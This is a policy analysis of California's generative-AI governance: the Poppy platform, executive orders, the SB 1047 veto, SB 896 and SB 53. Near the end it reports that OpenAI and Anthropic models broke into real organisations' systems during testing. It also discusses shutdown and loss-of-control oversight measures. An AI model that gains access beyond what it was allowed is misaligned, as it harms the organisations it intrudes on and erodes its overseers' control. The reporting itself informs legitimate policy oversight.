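CDT began a free pilot of Poppy on 29 September 2025, with a limit of 100 users per agency, according to StateScoop. It opened Poppy to all departments on 1 July 2026. By then, more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments had used it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). The State of California's *Poppy* lists over 2,800 employees in 67 departments. Both counts average around 40 users per department, well under the limit. CDT said users reported saving time on high-volume tasks but did not say how much.

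Departments now pay $8 per user per month, or a fixed monthly fee of $7,500 to $50,000 for shared capacity, according to *Meet Poppy*, by the California Department of Technology (CDT). CDT asked for $1 million to run and expand the service in 2026–27 in its *Budget Change Proposal* (2026). At $8 a month, about 10,400 subscribers would cover that sum. The proposal's outcomes section lists expected benefits, such as cost savings and faster adoption, but includes no measurements from the pilot.

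CDT also assessed its own product, Poppy, and rated its risk moderate. Departments that use Poppy don't have to complete the risk form. This saves a lot of paperwork, and CDT limits the risk by forbidding staff to enter personal, health, tax or criminal justice data. But the form was meant to cover a department's planned use of a tool as well as the tool itself, and a single rating for the whole platform can't account for uses that CDT never considered.

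CDT warned in its budget request that without Poppy, agencies would turn to "disparate, off-the-shelf vendor solutions" with too little oversight. Since then the state has made such products cheaper for agencies. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that two days before Poppy's statewide launch, Newsom announced that state and local agencies could buy Claude at half price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced a similar agreement on 4 December 2026, with half-price usage and no monthly platform fee. Statewide agreements are easier to supervise than scattered contracts, but Poppy now has to compete with them. The California Department of Technology (2026) announced that in September it began offering departments their own Poppy environments, where they can choose the models and features.

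### Executive Order N-5-26

Under the 2024 rules, a vendor discloses whether its product contains GenAI, and the department buying it judges the risk of using it. On 30 March 2026, Newsom signed a second executive order, N-5-26, which could extend the review to the vendor's own conduct. He gave CDT and the Department of General Services 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against misuse of their technology. The certifications would cover illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models with harmful bias, and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance and detention.

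Newsom also asked GovOps how the state could avoid contracts with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This test is narrow because it would not exclude a company that settles its cases.

All of this was a request for advice. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) used the word "explore" for the stronger standards. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) noted that Newsom would decide whether and how to adopt the recommendations. The order doesn't specify who, if anyone, would check a company's statements, or tell departments to review their existing contracts.

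The instruction on federal supply-chain designations has a more immediate effect. When the federal government newly labels a company a supply-chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the decision. If the officer finds it improper, CDT and General Services must issue guidance so that state departments can easily keep buying from the company. Newsom named no company, but *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*, by the law firm Wiley, discusses the order alongside litigation between the federal government and Anthropic.

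The 120-day deadline was 28 July 2026. By then the state had given employees access to vetted GenAI tools, as instructed, through Poppy and the Claude agreement, and had published its expanded training guide. Newsom had also asked for a pilot website that would organise government services around life events, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. He introduced the site, AskCA, on 9 September, 43 days late. The Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) describes it as a prototype that still needed volunteer testers. More than 100 general users had tried it, along with job seekers and people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

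Newsom also wanted a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* fits the description and includes advice on vendor contracts, but it is undated and doesn't mention the order. There is no public record of the guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video, which was due on the same day.

The recommendations on vendor certifications aren't public either. The order required CDT and General Services to submit them only to Newsom, so he may have had them since July. Until he adopts some version of them, companies selling GenAI to California face the disclosure and risk rules that the state introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025.

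## How the order was used in the debate over frontier AI bills

Newsom's 2023 order contained one instruction about catastrophic threats. It told two centres inside Cal OES, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the State Threat Assessment Center, to analyse how GenAI could endanger the state's energy system, including through mass casualty events. The analysis was due by March 2024, Courthouse News reported. Any public recommendations accompanying a classified briefing were to cover subjects such as testing and human control. Newsom cited this work in September 2024 when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models.

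### What Cal OES is known to have done

Newsom gave the fullest public account in a short message about a different bill, SB 896, which he signed on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that Cal OES had been working with frontier model companies to analyse risks to energy infrastructure, and that it had brought power providers together to share information about threats and security strategies. He told Cal OES to carry out the same assessment for water, and then for communications.

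Cal OES had done some work on energy, but Newsom did not say it had finished. In his veto message the same day, six months after the deadline, he wrote that agencies "are performing risk analyses" of threats to critical infrastructure. The agencies may have been late, or they may have briefed him on time and continued the work. The veto message also made the work sound broader than it was, since by Newsom's own account Cal OES had not yet started on water or communications.

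SB 896 turned the analysis into a continuing duty. Under California's Government Code, Cal OES must analyse GenAI threats to critical infrastructure "as appropriate", give the results to the governor and send the Legislature an annual high-level summary. There is no public record of any summary or recommendations, though legislators may have received summaries privately.

In July 2025 an Assembly committee considered a bill to require human oversight of AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes Cal OES's duty under SB 896 but reports no findings from that work. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, complained that the state had no standard approach to human oversight, a subject on which Newsom had invited recommendations. Meanwhile, the state's grid operator had begun using machine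 learning to forecast solar and wind output and was preparing to use AI to manage outages.

Cal OES may also have lacked the information for a thorough analysis. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) covers the year to June 2024, when the energy analysis was due. The centre was working with a unit of the State Threat Assessment Center to try to identify vulnerable systems across the state. It had previously relied on outside organisations to report problems voluntarily, and many of them still faced legal, regulatory and technical obstacles to sharing information.

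### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

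Under the bill, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would have had to identify their customers. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and a consortium within GovOps to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

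The bill dealt with some of the same dangers as the energy analysis. Cal OES was studying what attackers might target, while Wiener wanted AI companies to make sure their models could not help the attackers.

### The reasons Newsom gave for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would cover only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He said the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security, and might also hold back useful innovation.

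Newsom then objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

He also wanted regulation informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He accepted that California might have to act alone, but said its approach must be based on science. As examples of expert work under way, he cited the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' analyses, under the 2023 order, of threats to infrastructure.

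Newsom added that efforts like these had led to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous month. This overstates the order's role. Most of the bills on his office's list concern matters such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising, performers' digital likenesses and health insurance decisions, and only the entry for SB 896 mentions the order.

### Whether the order's work could replace duties on developers

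An analysis of the power grid can show where utilities need better defences, but not whether a company has tested its newest model for the ability to attack them, unless the company agrees to share its results. Cal OES was talking to frontier companies, but the order did not require them to cooperate or to change a model if Cal OES found a problem. The federal institute had no power to compel them either.

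The state's purchasing rules are similarly limited. They affect only developers that want to sell to the state, and only for that purchase, so they don't cover a criminal using the same model from home.

Newsom's preference for judging AI by its use resembles the approach of the November 2023 risk report, which defined high risk through decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and benefits. This approach works when an identifiable organisation deploys a system for a known purpose, but it works badly when someone secretly asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a weapon. Nobody can classify that use in advance, and only the developer can test before release whether the chatbot would help.

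The point about small models is good, but it supports covering more models or passing a second law. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because SB 1047 put its duties on developers and computing providers. A clinic that used a large model to summarise letters would have had no duties under the bill.

Wiener said the veto meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions, at a time when Congress seemed unable to act. He said it was absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. He also thought the veto message contradicted itself by criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

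Newsom's best defence is that he never claimed the analyses could replace regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". On this view, he was asking for time. Nobody knew in 2024 how well computing power would continue to indicate how dangerous a model was, and a poor law could have been difficult to repair once companies had adapted to it. This is a reasonable case for a year's delay, especially as he signed a frontier bill a year later. But the infrastructure work added little to this case, because its results were classified or unfinished and nobody outside the administration, including Wiener, could judge whether they supported the veto.

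### Other explanations for the veto

The order takes up one sentence of the veto message, and Newsom's main objections don't depend on it. He had other reasons to be cautious. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did large venture capital investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on developers who release their models openly.

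Newsom also raised competitiveness in his veto message, noting near the beginning that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic had written to him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had asked him to sign it.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors mattered to Newsom, but it seems unlikely that he would have signed SB 1047 even without the order. The order gave him a way to show that he was already doing something about catastrophic risk.

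### SB 896 and the expert group

When Newsom announced the veto, he also announced two steps that built on the order. One was SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, which put parts of the order into statute. An earlier version, from July, would have done much more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896* (2024), it included the purchasing guidelines, the inventory of high-risk uses, the testing environments, staff training and the criteria for judging effects on the workforce. The bill had passed the Senate 38–0 and had no registered opposition.

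The section that became law keeps only four of the order's duties: updating the risk report, analysing threats to infrastructure, considering GenAI purchases, and considering GenAI's effect on agencies' regulations. A separate provision requires agencies to disclose when they use GenAI to communicate with the public.

The infrastructure duty became broader but weaker. The July version covered energy, with a strategy for assessing other sectors later, and would have given the Legislature the full analysis. The final law covers all critical infrastructure but gives legislators only the summary, so they lost their best chance to examine the evidence Newsom was citing against SB 1047.

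Newsom's other step was to form a group of experts to develop "workable guardrails". Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) presents the group as building on the partnership with Berkeley and Stanford that followed the order. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes and Fei-Fei Li, the two academics from the May 2024 summit, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The order influenced this step more clearly than it influenced the veto, because it had given Newsom a working relationship with people he could turn to. The panel he chose was not neutral, though, as Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 about three weeks before it passed.

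The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, drawing on research, historical comparisons and simulations. The report favoured more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. It viewed thresholds based on computing power more favourably than Newsom had, finding computing power the most attractive cost-based measure for the time being, though best combined with other measures.

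Government Technology reported that the experts published while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation. They argued that carefully written state policies could protect consumers and still leave room for federal action.

### SB 53 against the veto's objections

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener again wrote the bill. The law requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

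| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Financial threshold | Training cost over $100 million | Heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write and follow one; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish one and follow it |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
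| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To Cal OES within 15 days |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

Newsom's first objection applies to SB 53 almost as well as it did to SB 1047. The computing threshold is the same, so the law still doesn't cover a small, specialised model that could help design a pathogen. The revenue test narrows coverage further. SB 53 also takes no account of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting.

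The law does more to meet his wish for adaptability. The Governor of California (2025) highlighted the Department of Technology's duty to recommend updates every year based on technical developments and international standards. But SB 1047 also allowed for change, through regulations that the new board would approve.

By 2025 Newsom also had the experts' report, and SB 53 follows many of its recommendations, which may have satisfied his concerns about evidence. But SB 53 kept the threshold approach he had criticised and dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the power to block a release. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the veto than the choice of threshold did.

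### What Cal OES receives under SB 53

SB 53 gave Cal OES some of the information that, under the 2023 order, it could only request. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, one of the two centres Newsom had asked to do the energy analysis.

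If an incident presents an imminent danger, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply. The Legislature exempted individual reports from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly anonymised account of the incidents.

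SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also has a gap. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify on that ground.

### From cyber defence to a "kill switch"

That gap became important in the summer of 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases where its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, described these cases to legislators on 10 August, at a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

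Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program the same day. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) says it builds on his "executive order on artificial intelligence", but its opening summary doesn't make clear whether this means the 2023 order or N-5-26. The programme is the closest thing to a public successor to the energy analysis. It is part of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is to use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. The CSDA (2026), an association of local special districts, reported that local governments and infrastructure operators would get access to better defences and that every state agency would appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. Three days before the announcement, a severe cyberattack hit Suisun City.

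Guru, speaking for Anthropic, told the hearing that the state's security operations centre had already found 40 vulnerabilities using the company's standard models. She did not say how serious the flaws were or how many the state had fixed. Even so, this is a more concrete result than anything published from the 2023 infrastructure analysis.

In September, Newsom again focused on the developers. He signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. On 18 September he issued another executive order, N-9-26, to speed up both laws. He also gave experts two months to recommend further changes, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent verifiers working inside the companies' labs, and a broader definition of safety incidents that would cover the Hugging Face attack.

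Two of these ideas, the shutdown mechanism and outside checks, had been in SB 1047. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) contrasts the new order with Newsom's rejection of tougher rules two years earlier. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) instead stresses continuity, tracing the state's AI framework back to the 2023 order. Newsom was now citing that order as the start of a programme to regulate the industry, though in 2024 he had cited it as a reason to wait for more evidence. The recent incidents seem to explain his change of position better than anything his agencies had learned under the 2023 order.

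Newsom signed more AI bills on 30 September, including worker protections, according to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The experts' recommendations followed on 18 November. The experts want the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under their recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

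Standards for every company would partly address Newsom's 2024 concern about small models, which SB 53 did not address. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and the next governor will have to decide whether to enact them. The next governor could also withdraw the 2023 order without the Legislature's approval, though SB 896 and SB 53 would stay in force.
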